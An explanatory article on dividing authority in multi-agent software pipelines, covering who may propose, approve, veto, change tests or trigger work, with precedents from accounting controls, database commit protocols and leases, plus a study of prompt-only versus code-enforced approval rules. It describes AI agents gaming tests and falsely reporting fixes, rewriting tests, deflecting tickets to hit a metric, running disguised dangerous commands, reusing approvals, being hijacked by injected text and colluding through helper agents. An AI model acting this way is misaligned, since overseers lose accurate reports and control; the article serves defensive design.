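# Authority and veto design in multi-agent pipelines: who may block a deployment, change the tests or trigger other work

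## What authority means in a pipeline of agents

Authority in a multi-agent pipeline is the power each participant has to put a change forward, stop it or alter the checks it has to pass. The participants are people, ordinary programs and, more recently, agents. An agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools to edit files, run commands or call services over many steps. A pipeline is the sequence of steps that carries work from request to release. Agents do some of the steps and ordinary code does the rest. Engineers may fix the sequence in advance, or a model may generate it for each job.

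Teams used to build such pipelines from their own scripts. By June 2026, commercial coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code included the parts for building them, as the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) observed in *Loop Engineering*. These parts include schedules that start work, separate copies of the code so that agents do not overwrite each other's files, connections to issue trackers and chat, and sub-agents that can check each other's output. Teams still decide what each part may do.

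### A bug report at a payment service

Suppose a company runs a payment service, and a customer complains of being charged twice for one order. The connection had timed out, so the customer's app sent the request again, and the service charged for both requests.

A triage agent reads the report, decides that it describes a software fault and not a forgotten purchase, and passes it to a coding agent. The coding agent searches the code, edits it and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main copy. The pipeline then runs the tests, small programs that check whether the service does what it should. A review agent, a second language model with different instructions, reads the change. A deployment step, a plain script, releases the new version to customers.

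After the release, a monitor, also ordinary code, tracks the rates of failed and duplicated payments. If either rate climbs, the monitor can start a rollback, in which one step restores the previous version, another confirms that payments go through, and an agent writes up what happened for the engineer on duty. The rollback steps form a subgraph, a group of pipeline steps that another step or an outside event can start as a unit. An event that starts a pipeline or a subgraph, such as the customer's report or the monitor's alarm, is a trigger.

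The company is invented, but its pipeline design is ordinary. Osmani describes a loop that runs every morning, reads the previous day's test failures, open issues and recent commits, and sends a sub-agent to draft a fix for each finding worth pursuing. A second sub-agent reviews the draft against the tests and the project's written conventions. The loop opens the pull request and updates the ticket by itself, and sends whatever it cannot handle to Osmani's inbox.

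### Six powers

Engineers call any person, agent or program a principal if it can hold permissions and be named in a log as the source of an action. The principal that produces a change is the maker (here the coding agent), and a different principal that judges it is a checker. The principals at the payment service can hold six powers between them.

To propose is to put a change forward. To approve is to give the sign-off that lets a release go ahead once the checks have passed. A veto is the power to stop an outcome by refusing an agreement it requires. A team can easily separate approval from veto by letting a failing test stop the release while still requiring sign-off when the tests pass. The test run is a gate, a point that work may not pass until it meets a stated condition. It is a deterministic gate because ordinary code decides the result and gives the same verdict on the same input.

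The fourth power is to change the tests, which changes the standard the work has to meet. The fifth is to trigger other work, as the monitor does when it starts the rollback. The last is to wake a person, which is the urgent form of escalation. Escalation means handing a decision to a person, either at once or through a queue.

Here is one way to share the powers out. It is a starting point for the example and no recommendation.

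| Principal | Propose | Approve | Veto | Change the tests | Trigger other work | Wake a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Coding agent | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Test run | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Review agent | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Deployment step | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Monitor | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
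| Engineer on duty | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Engineer who owns the tests | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

A team can change any cell independently, and a single change can alter how the whole pipeline works. If the review agent gains the power to approve, a fix can reach customers without any person looking at it. A coding agent that gains the power to change the tests can get past a failing test by rewriting it.

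GitHub, where many companies keep their code, offers several of these cells as settings for its Copilot agents. According to GitHub, its coding agent can push changes to only one branch (a side copy of the code) and can't approve them, merge them or mark its own pull request as ready for review. GitHub controls the power to trigger other work separately. It treats the coding agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so the automated jobs that would run on its changes, including tests, wait until a person clicks a button. Since March 2026, a repository's administrator has been able to remove that wait, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Removing it gives faster feedback on whether tests pass, but GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* warns that unreviewed code may then get write access to the repository or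 access to its secrets.

By default, GitHub's Copilot review agent only comments, without approving a change or requesting changes, as *Copilot code review* explains. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, added in September, that lets a team count the agent's approval toward the number the repository requires. If someone pushes new commits afterwards, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

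When GitHub's coding agent finishes a task and asks someone for a review, that person's approval does not count toward the required number of approvals, and GitHub's *Review Copilot output* tells them to find another reviewer. This is a form of separation of duties, the rule that no principal may both propose and approve a sensitive action.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

The deployment step has "no" in every column of the table, even though it releases new code to customers. It holds the credentials for the live service and uses them when the gates have opened, with no discretion. The table lists what each principal is authorized to do, which can differ a good deal from what it is technically able to do.

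An agent's ability to act comes from its tools and credentials, and can differ from what it is permitted to do. If the coding agent works on a machine that also stores the deployment key, it is able to release code even when its instructions forbid it. A monitor that is permitted to start a rollback can't do so if its credential has expired.

The instructions in that example are a prompt, the text that a model receives before and during its work. A prompt can assign a role, such as "You are the reviewer. Do not edit files." The model processes that instruction along with everything else it reads, including the customer's bug report and the comments in the code. The instruction probably makes editing less likely, but the model still has the editing tool. An enforced permission is checked where the request arrives. The server that stores the code looks up which principal sent the request and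 refuses it if a rule forbids it, whatever text the model has produced. GitHub's limit on where its coding agent may push is an enforced permission. By contrast, Codex users define a sub-agent in a short file with a name, a description and instructions. Calling the sub-agent a verifier in that file gives it a job, but whether its verdict can stop anything depends on the code around it.

Chris Lema's *What 'Loops to Graphs' Looks Like in Production* (2026) describes a system that separates what an agent may change from what it must leave to a person. Five agents look for sales leads for Lema's company, and one of them, the Analyst, studies how well the others' search channels perform. The Analyst may adjust the weights that score a channel, but code blocks any adjustment until people have ruled on ten of that channel's leads, and then limits it to steps of twenty percent between a fixed floor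 and ceiling. The Analyst may not change company policy, such as which industries to approach. If the evidence conflicts with a ruling, it may only file a note saying so, and Lema decides. When Lema wrote, the system was seven days old and had received four human rulings, and the adjustment step was calculating changes without applying them. The system is a good illustration of how to divide powers, but there is no evidence yet of how well the division works.

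Any enforced check also needs a rule for what happens when it cannot finish. If the review agent's provider has an outage while the double-charge fix is waiting, the pipeline can fail closed, which blocks the fix, or fail open, which lets it through unreviewed. A team that hasn't chosen between these will discover the pipeline's default behavior during an outage.

### Success at the wrong task

Suppose the coding agent reads the complaint about the double charge, decides the problem is the second entry in the customer's order history, and hides duplicate entries. The existing tests check only the order history, so they pass, and the agent reports the bug as fixed even though the service still charges the customer twice.

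No step in this sequence threw an error. The AI Corner's *One Sensor Is Not a System* describes this as the real difference from older automation. A task in Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling workflows, either succeeds or throws an error, but a step run by a model can also do the wrong task and report success.

Both scripts and agents can do the wrong thing and still report success. A test suite with a missing case, for example, often passes faulty code. But a script makes the same mistake on every run, and an engineer can find the line responsible. An agent interprets its task afresh each time, so two differently worded complaints about the same fault may lead to two different repairs, one of them useless. Its report of success is therefore little evidence that the next step can rely on. Osmani calls "done" a claim, not a proof. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when an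 agent scores well on a measure, such as passing the tests, without doing the work that the measure stands for.

An ordinary step that hits an error stops the pipeline by itself, but an agent that has misread its task carries on, so something else needs the power to stop it. In *The Coming Loop*, Armin Ronacher (2026) found this arrangement in many of the systems that people were building on top of coding agents. A machine takes work from a queue, attempts it and stops. A harness, the program around the model, then decides whether the work is finished. If it isn't, the harness continues the session, starts a new one or sends the task to another machine.

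### From loops to graphs

The current wording of the question dates from the summer of 2026. Osmani's essay of 7 June popularised the term "loop engineering", meaning designing the system that prompts the agents instead of prompting them oneself. The essay built on a remark by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who had stopped prompting Claude and now wrote loops to do it. On 18 July Peter Steinberger, a developer who had joined OpenAI to work on multi-agent systems, asked followers on X, "Are we still talking loops or did we shift to graphs yet?" Steinberger was joking about how fast the vocabulary changes. Within hours someone had declared loop engineering dead, and by Sunday, according to Turing Post's *Is graph engineering real*, there were courses and roadmaps for graph engineering.

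That same weekend Carlos E. Perez, a writer on AI, took the joke seriously in an essay called *From Loop Engineering to Graph Engineering?* Perez describes a loop as a process that picks a metric, sets a target, measures the gap, acts to close it and repeats. Lema retells the essay's opening example, in which a support chatbot's rate of resolved tickets rose for five months while the rate of departing customers doubled, because the bot had learned to deflect tickets without solving them. A loop tracks only its own metric. It also cannot check whether its target is right, settle a conflict with a neighbouring loop, or detect when its measurements no longer match the facts.

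Perez's remedy for each of these is to add another loop that checks or constrains the first. One loop watches a second metric that would reveal whether the first is gaming its target, a slower one controls the target, an arbiter settles conflicts, and an audit checks whether the measurements match reality. The payment service's monitor already uses a second metric. Refusing every second payment attempt would end double charges but also turn away customers whose first attempt had failed, so the monitor watches failed payments too. The note *Graph Engineering* restates the idea by saying that reliability depends on which loops feed, watch or can veto which others. Perez adds that some rules must be protected from change by any loop that would benefit from weakening them. The standard example is the held-out test, which the agent being judged can neither see nor change. The essay also warns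 that loops that only confirm one another verify nothing.

In a graph, the boxes are nodes and the links between them are edges. The AI Corner points out that writers in the debate used these words for unrelated things. In most agent software, a node is a unit of work and an edge determines what runs next. For Perez, a node is a whole feedback loop and an edge is a relation of authority. An arrow in a diagram therefore may not show what an agent is allowed to do. In a drawing of the payment pipeline, the arrow from the coding agent to the review agent will look the same whether the review agent can block the change or, like Copilot's by default, can only comment on it.

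LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, replied on 22 July in *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph* (Runkle and Chase, 2026) that it had been representing agent systems as graphs all along. Runkle and Chase allowed that, on a generous reading, the contents of a node had changed, since early nodes held plain code or a single model call and a node could now hold a full agent run. LangChain has a product to promote, but Turing Post, which has none, agrees that workflow engines and state machines had done versions of this for decades. The reply is convincing about graphs that determine what runs next. It deals less with authority, Perez's subject, though one of its examples is a compliance workflow that requires approval before any outside action.

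Who draws the graph also changed. In late May, Anthropic had released a preview of dynamic workflows for Claude Code, in which the model writes a program that coordinates sub-agents and a separate runtime executes it. The AI Corner considers this more consequential than anything coined in July. It complicates the table of powers, because an agent that writes the pipeline also chooses which checks the pipeline contains, unless the permissions are stored somewhere its program cannot alter.

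Engineers who accept all of this still disagree about who or what should hold these powers. Some want fixed rules in ordinary code, outside the models, to decide what may pass, so that the system enforces the important steps and nobody has to hope, as Runkle and Chase put it, that the model makes the right call. Others would let a second model block the first because, in Osmani's experience, a model judges its own code far too leniently. A third group wants only people to approve consequential changes because, as Osmani (2026) argues in *Own the Outer Loop*, someone must be able to explain what changed and why it was safe. Others would keep blocking gates to a minimum and focus on noticing bad releases quickly and undoing them.

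## Older practice in accounting, databases and workflow engines

The four camps disagree about who should be able to block a deployment, change the tests or trigger other work, but they borrow from the same older rules. Accountants had to stop one employee from both requesting and approving a payment. Database engineers needed several machines to agree on an outcome even though any of them might crash halfway through.

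### Two keys

*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) explains separation of duties with the example of a purchase order. An employee who can both create and approve orders can invent one and pocket the money. If different people must do the two steps, they have to conspire to commit the fraud, which makes it easier to expose.

In computing, Simon and Zurko trace the idea to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "separation of privilege" in a list of eight principles for protecting information. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham, who had observed two years earlier that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open the lock. At the payment service, the double-charge fix needs both a passing test run and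 an engineer's approval before release. Malicious instructions hidden in a bug report may fool the coding agent, but that alone won't get the code released.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the principle into commercial computing in 1987. Military systems mainly guarded secrets, while a business also needs its records to be right. Clark and Wilson divided each process into steps and gave each step to a different person, as a defence against error as well as fraud. They also suggested choosing the people at random, so that two colluders could end up on the same transaction only by luck. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then called the National Bureau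 of Standards.)

One of Clark and Wilson's rules is that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. In a deployment pipeline, this means the engineer who signs off the deployment script should not use it to start releases. But as Simon and Zurko point out, the model did not record who had certified what, so a security administrator had to remember this and enforce the rule by hand.

The modern version is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which NIST was still updating in August 2025. It requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and set up access to match. NIST adds that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions, and that organisations should consider all their systems together because a violation can span several. For example, if the coding agent can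 only propose changes on the code server but its cloud credential can start the deployment step, an auditor who looks at either system alone will find nothing wrong.

Splitting a task deters a dishonest clerk because the clerk fears getting caught, and it is unclear how much of that deterrence applies to a language model. Splitting a task also guards against error, and that benefit should transfer better, provided the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the maker.

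### Never both on the same item

The simplest version of the rule, static separation, bars anyone who holds one role from ever holding the other. If the payment service applied it to its staff, an engineer who writes fixes could never approve one, even a colleague's. Simon and Zurko consider this too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles.

Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but restricts how they use them. The form most useful for pipelines applies the restriction to each item separately, so an engineer may write one fix and approve another, but may not approve their own. Under GitHub's rule for its coding agent, for example, the person who asked the agent for a pull request can't give it the required approval but can still approve other pull requests.

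Nash and Poland argued for item-by-item separation after studying a commercial device that protected financial transactions. As Simon and Zurko describe it, the device's owner appointed two groups of authorising officers with no shared members. Each day a manager picked one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed authorisation from both groups. The manager was not supposed to be one of the officers, although the documentation allowed small companies to combine the roles.

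Taken literally, Nash and Poland's rule is too strict as well, because it bars anyone from acting twice on the same item. The coding agent could open a pull request but couldn't push a correction after the review agent found a mistake. Simon and Zurko's history-based rule avoids this by letting one participant do several steps on an item, but not all of them. The coding agent can then draft and revise the fix, but somebody else has to approve it. To enforce this, the server needs a reliable log of who did what to which item.

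The log also has to identify people correctly. Simon and Zurko distinguish a user from a principal, since one user may have several accounts, and they want duties separated between users. An engineer who runs a coding agent under one account and a review agent under another satisfies a rule that separates duties between principals, but still controls both sides of the check. The server can detect this only if it has a record that both accounts belong to the same engineer.

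### A vote in which anyone can abort

When a customer pays, the service has to record the charge in one database and mark the order as paid in another. If only one database saves its change, either the charge is recorded but the order looks unpaid, or the order is marked as paid with no record of the charge. The two-phase commit protocol prevents this. *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) gave an early account of it, and *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) set it out precisely. Each database is a participant that votes on whether to save its change, and a program called the coordinator (Gray and Lamport's "transaction manager") collects the votes.

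1. The first database does its part of the work without making it final, and saves enough to disk to finish the job even after a crash. It is now "prepared", and it sends a message to the coordinator to report this.
2. The coordinator asks the second database to prepare.
3. The second database either prepares and reports back, or aborts.
4. Once the coordinator has heard "prepared" from both, it writes the decision to commit to its own disk and sends it to both.
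5. Each database makes its change final when the message arrives.

Either database can abort for any reason until it has prepared, and an abort by one ends the whole transaction. The coordinator can also abort at any time before it commits. If a database doesn't respond, the coordinator can wait for a set period and then abort. The customer then has to try again, but the records stay consistent.

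A coordinator crash causes more trouble. Once a database has prepared, it can no longer abort on its own. If the coordinator crashes after both databases have prepared but before either receives its decision, neither can safely commit or abort, because the coordinator may have aborted the transaction or already sent the other database a message to commit. Both must wait until someone repairs the coordinator.

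A release that needs unanimous agreement has the same weak point. Suppose the test run, the review agent and the engineer must all approve a fix, and a small program collects their verdicts. Any of the three can block the fix by refusing or by never answering. If the program crashes after all three have approved, the fix is not released, and none of the three can safely assume that it was. Teams that think carefully about their reviewers can easily overlook this program.

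Replacing a coordinator that goes quiet is hard because it may only be slow. Gray and Lamport criticise a standard textbook for not explaining what a participant should do when two processes claim to be the coordinator. Their solution uses 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as F + 1 of them are working, so five coordinators can survive the loss of two. With F = 0, it reduces to ordinary two-phase commit. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes another approach, three-phase commit, which adds a round of messages so that a crashed participant no longer delays the coordinator's answer to the client. The same source still often prefers two-phase commit, with a group of replicated machines in place of each participant.

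### Approval by k of n

A team can also require k approvals from a pool of n possible approvers. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe static separation of duty similarly in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, as a requirement that a sensitive task need the cooperation of at least a certain number of users. Blocking a change takes n − k + 1 refusals, so no single member of the pool has a veto unless k equals n. The options for a pool of three are as follows.

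| Approvals required | Refusals needed to block | Approvers who can be absent | Mistaken approvals that let a bad change through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

How often each rule gives the wrong answer depends on how often the approvers err and whether they err together.

Votes can also carry different weights, as in a scheme by Ravi Sandhu that Simon and Zurko describe. With weighted votes, a team can remove someone's veto by accident. Suppose the engineer's approval counts for two, each review agent's counts for one, and a release needs three. With two review agents, no release can pass without the engineer's approval. If the team adds a third review agent to improve coverage, the agents can approve a release without the engineer.

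Majority votes in databases have mathematical proofs that they preserve a decision when some machines go down. Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine stops without taking any incorrect action. The proofs don't cover a panel of review agents, which has to judge whether a change is good, because an agent that has misread the fix will keep running and vote for it.

### What a veto costs

Computer scientists divide the requirements on a system into safety properties (nothing bad happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). At the payment service, "no code reaches customers without passing the tests" is a safety property, and "every sound fix eventually reaches customers" is a liveness property.

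Safety is easy to achieve if a system never has to complete any work. Gray and Lamport mention the trivial commit protocol in which every participant always aborts, which keeps the databases consistent but never completes a payment. A release pipeline that rejected every change would likewise prevent all bad releases and be useless.

A veto can only block releases, and a veto holder who is absent blocks harmless releases as well as harmful ones. Suppose five people must all approve a release, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of answering the same day. All five will answer on about 77 percent of days. If only three of the five need to approve, enough of them will answer on more than 99.8 percent of days.

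Better engineering can't entirely remove the conflict between consistency and progress. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson that implies no deterministic commit protocol can guarantee both if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail. Practical protocols therefore always guarantee consistency, but they guarantee progress only when machines and networks respond in reasonable time.

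A pipeline can be safe in this sense, breaking none of its rules, while people are still being harmed. While the double-charge fix waits for a missing reviewer, the old version keeps charging people twice. NIST's dual authorization control requires two people to approve certain commands, but NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of that requirement when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A separate control provides for an audited override, which lets named roles bypass the access rules under conditions set in advance and records that they did. The payment service could let the engineer on duty release an urgent fix alone and have somebody else read the log entry the next morning.

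### Approvals that arrive late

A veto does less damage if it has a time limit. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed such limits for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited time. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server must get that computer's approval before anyone changes the file. If the computer can't be reached, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

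In Gray and Cheriton's measurements of their own system, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what it was when computers checked with the server at every read. Longer leases saved little more and meant longer waits after a crash. The server also stopped granting new leases on a file once a change to it was waiting, so holders couldn't block the change forever by renewing. A team could similarly give its review agent a two-hour hold on each fix, with no renewal while customers are waiting.

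But Gray and Cheriton's server can safely go ahead after a lease expires because the holder stops relying on its copy at the same moment. A review agent's hold has no such safeguard, so if it expires before the agent has read the code, the fix goes out unreviewed.

Expiry also creates a problem when the holder doesn't notice it. The database researcher Martin Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lease on a file, freezes for longer than the lease lasts, then resumes and writes to the file. Checking the clock just before writing doesn't help, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which it held up packets for about 90 seconds. He argues that because a timeout is only a guess that something has gone wrong, a system's correctness should never depend on it, though its speed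 may.

Kleppmann's remedy is the fencing token, a number that goes up every time someone acquires the lease. The holder sends the number with each request, and the storage server rejects any request whose number is lower than one it has already processed. A release can use the same trick:

- The engineer approves the first version of the double-charge fix, and a deployment run starts with token 33. Its machine then freezes.
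- The run's lease expires. Meanwhile the engineer spots a flaw in the fix and approves a corrected version, which a second run releases with token 34.
- The first machine recovers and tries to release the flawed version, on the strength of an approval that was genuine when the engineer gave it. The live service has already processed token 34, so it refuses token 33.

Without the tokens, the old version would replace the new one and every log would show an approved release. The live service has to make the check because the frozen machine cannot detect that it is out of date. A deliberate rollback needs a new token, 35 in this case, even though it restores older code.

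Fencing tokens put requests in order but don't show which code somebody approved. The approval itself has to identify the exact version. GitHub's practice of cancelling an approval when new commits arrive has much the same effect.

Some products now generate the tokens themselves. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, builds them into its locks and credits Kleppmann's article and a paper on Chubby, Google's lock service. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness, and only the second kind needs tokens. If two triage agents read the same bug report, the company wastes a few cents, but two simultaneous releases can leave the live service running a mixture of versions.

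### Waiting for days

A pipeline that needs an answer from a person on Friday may not get it until Monday. An ordinary script would have to keep running all weekend, and it would lose its place if its machine restarted. Workflow engines solve this by saving a job's state outside the program that runs it.

Temporal, an open-source workflow engine, records every completed step in a history. If the machine running a job fails, another replays the history and continues from the same point. The replay reuses the recorded results of finished steps, including calls to a language model, so a review agent that rejected a fix before the crash can't accept it on replay. A job that needs a person's decision waits for an outside message, called a signal, and can wait for weeks without keeping a program busy.

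AWS Step Functions, Amazon's hosted workflow engine, does the same job with a task token. When a run reaches the approval step, the engine generates a token, sends it with the approval request and pauses the run. The run resumes when someone returns the token with a decision, and a standard run can last up to a year. Anyone with both the token and permission to call the service can answer for the approver, so the coding agent should have neither.

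Temporal and Step Functions both let the designer set a time limit on the wait. When the limit passes in Temporal, the waiting code receives a timeout result and continues with whatever the developer wrote next. Step Functions treats a timeout as an error, and the run fails unless the designer has directed that error to another step. If no limit is set, a Step Functions run can wait on a forgotten approval until it reaches its one-year maximum.

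Choosing what a pipeline does when an approval request times out is a decision about authority, although it may take only a single line of code. The pipeline can fail closed by rejecting the request, which makes silence a veto, or fail open by continuing, which treats silence as consent. It can also pass the request to someone else, but it then needs a rule for what happens if that person doesn't answer either.

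Failing closed is usually the better default for a release, partly because someone will ask why a fix hasn't gone out, whereas nobody may notice a review that never happened. The opposite is true of at least one step in the payment service, the rollback. If duplicate payments are climbing and the confirmation needed for the rollback doesn't come, waiting means more double charges, and restoring a version that worked yesterday is probably the smaller risk. A single timeout rule for the whole pipeline would get one of these cases wrong.

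A durable wait preserves an approval request but doesn't update it when the code changes. After nine days, the engineer may approve a fix for code that other people have since rewritten. The approval should expire, or the pipeline should rerun the tests before acting on it.

### Budgets and the main branch

These rules all judge one change or request at a time, whereas Google's error budgets apply to a service as a whole. In the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google's engineers argued that perfect reliability is the wrong target for almost any service, because users can't tell it from something slightly less and the last fraction is very expensive. A team sets a target, such as 99.9 percent of requests succeeding, and treats the remaining 0.1 percent as its error budget, the share of requests that are allowed to fail.

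If the payment service handles ten million requests in four weeks, a 99.9 percent target gives it a budget of 10,000 failures. A bad release that causes 4,000 failures uses 40 percent of that budget. Under a sample policy Google published in 2018, a team that has overspent its budget for the past four weeks halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target.

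Google introduced the budgets to settle a recurring argument between its product developers, who wanted to release quickly, and its reliability engineers, who wanted to avoid outages. Each release could turn into a negotiation. With a budget, the two sides agree on a number in advance, and the measurement determines whether a release can go ahead. The method is crude, since it can delay a good change because of failures that other changes caused.

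It also depends on what the team measures. When the payment service charges a customer twice, both requests succeed, so a budget that counts only failed requests would show a healthy service. The monitor in the example therefore also counts duplicate payments.

Many teams apply a stricter rule to their main branch, the shared copy of the code from which they make releases. Graydon Hoare, the creator of the programming language Rust, popularised it in 2014 as the "not rocket science" rule, which requires software to automatically maintain a copy of the code that always passes all its tests. A program combines each approved change with the latest main branch, runs the tests on the result and updates the main branch only if they pass.

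Testing changes together catches faults that separate tests miss. Suppose the double-charge fix calls a function named "charge", while another pull request renames that function throughout the existing code. Each change passes its tests alone, but the two together break the service. The risk grows when many agents work on the same code at once, because each agent's copy lacks the changes the others are making.

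The drawback is that the test suite can block any change, good or bad. One test that fails at random can hold up the whole team, and deleting that test is the quickest way to resume work.

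## The case for rules enforced by code outside the models

The strictest of the four camps wants code to enforce every rule that binds an agent. In the payment example, the live service refuses an out-of-date token whatever the sending machine's logs contain. Similarly, a failing change stays off the main branch even if its author is sure the test is wrong. Engineers in this camp regard a prompt as a request. They hold that an agent has whatever authority the code around it allows, so a limit exists only if code enforces it.

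Supporters of enforced rules argue that a prompt is only one of the texts an agent reads, so anyone who can add to those texts can give the agent competing instructions. Training makes models better at resisting this, but nobody can list in advance the texts that will still get through. A permission enforced by code gives the same result whether the agent is careful, confused or hijacked by an attacker. It also stays in force when the model is replaced, whereas a prompt that restrained the old model may not restrain the new one.

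Anthropic describes its own agent, Claude Code, in similar terms. The Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. If a user forbids a tool outright, the program removes it from the model's context.

### When the rule exists only in the prompt

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), independent researcher Qishuai Jing tested how well a rule holds when it exists only in a prompt. Jing gave three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model ruled on 150 proposed actions, five times per action. The models gave 447 usable answers on openly dangerous actions, and 349 of those answers (78.1 percent) permitted the action.

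That figure is probably too high for a pipeline with people on call. Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls and never refused outright, so by this count it permitted everything. An engineer answering those requests would have stopped some of the actions. Counting requests as permission seems fair for an unattended agent.

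The inconsistency is harder to discount. Even with the models' randomness setting at zero, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, depending on the model, so a team that tests a prompt once and gets the right answer has learned little about the next run. The models also erred in opposite directions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asking for confirmation in 62.7 percent of its calls on ordinary, harmless work.

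### Four roles between the agent and the machine

Jing's alternative puts the check between the agent's proposal and its effect. The design takes its name from the Three Departments of imperial China, in which one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Jing adds an auditor. Suppose the coding agent wants to run a script that deletes duplicate charges from a test database:

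1. The planner drafts the action. It saves the script to a file and submits a structured request, a record that contains an operation from a fixed list, the full path of each file and the arguments.
2. The policy gate, which is ordinary code, compares the request with a file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve on the spot, and silence counts as a refusal after a fixed time.
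3. With its approval, the gate records a hash of the script. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.
4. The executor, which has the privileges to run the script, computes the hash again. If it matches and nobody has used the approval before, the executor runs the script and marks the approval as spent.
5. The auditor goes through the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

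The structured request removes a source of error because a record with named fields leaves much less to interpret than shell text, the commands a person would type into a terminal. The same shell command can be written in many ways, and a gate has to work out what each version will do. Jing's gate accepts both forms because agents still do much of their work through the shell.

Testing led to the conditions on the approval. In Jing's first version, the gate approved the description of an action without checking the file behind it, so an agent could get one file approved and run another. A later version blocked only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for a single use raised that to 100 percent. A deployment step may well need both a hash like Jing's and a fencing token.

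None of this works if the agent can edit the gate, its rules or the log, so Jing keeps all of them where the agent has no write access. Jing also cites a 2026 standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, which requires that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, make access decisions.

### What each layer stopped

Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases and froze it before testing any version of the system. It has 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions in disguise, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing ran it on eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full design. Five of the disguised actions could not have run on any variant, so the main results below cover the other 117.

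| Protection | Disguised attacks permitted, of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that reads command text | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full four-role design | 36 | 30.8% |
| The full design inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The last improvement came from a sandbox, which has little to do with separation of duties, and Jing warns against crediting it to the four roles. A sandbox limits which files and network connections a program can reach, whatever command started it. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the gate. Because the sandbox comes last in the sequence, the benchmark doesn't show how well it would do without the gate. A separate experiment provides some evidence. Jing ran real attack commands with the sandbox on and then off, and switching it off changed 45 of 88 from refused to executed, with no changes the other way.

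The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be scored had an effect, or 7.6 percent. The simulation had not predicted any of those five successes. The real sandbox is probably about as strong as the simulated one, but weak in different places.

Jing designed the hash check just before execution to stop tampering and reuse, and it raised the share of these attempts that the system blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 percent. It had no effect on disguised attacks. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, the system failed closed, refusing the action, in 87.5 percent of cases.

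The full design, including its sandbox, also wrongly denied 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 percent. The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox refused them because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. A team could fix this by generating both lists from one source. The gate used no model tokens, while asking a model for a decision cost $0.22 on average.

Enforcement code can have bugs too. Jing found four defects by running the benchmark and none by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the gate reject every request of certain kinds, so the system looked safer when part of it was broken. The log also lost 31 percent of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once. Jing fixed this with a lock that made each write about four and a half times slower. A rule that depends on who has already handled an item, like the history-based separation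 that Simon and Zurko proposed, can't be enforced reliably if the log loses that many entries.

Jing left collusion between agents out of the tests, which is a serious gap for anyone designing a multi-agent pipeline. According to an industry analysis Jing quotes, separation of duties works among people because a person can't approve their own request, but agents can get around this by routing requests through each other. If the coding agent can start a helper with approval rights, the log will show two principals even though one was acting for the other.

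### Counting who has to take part

To know whether a second principal is a real check, a team has to find out what each principal could do without the other. Chen, Huihao Jing and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this in *AuthorityLens*. They start with outcomes, such as the deletion of a file outside the project folder, and ignore role names and permission menus. For each outcome, they look for the smallest sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals that can bring it about but could not if any member dropped out.

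Their example is a bank that owes a client compensation. The outcome is that the money reaches the client's account.

- In system A, the case handler has no access to payments and nobody else is involved. No coalition is sufficient.
- In system B, the case handler can pay directly, so the case handler alone is a sufficient coalition.
- In system C, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one. The smallest sufficient coalition has two members.

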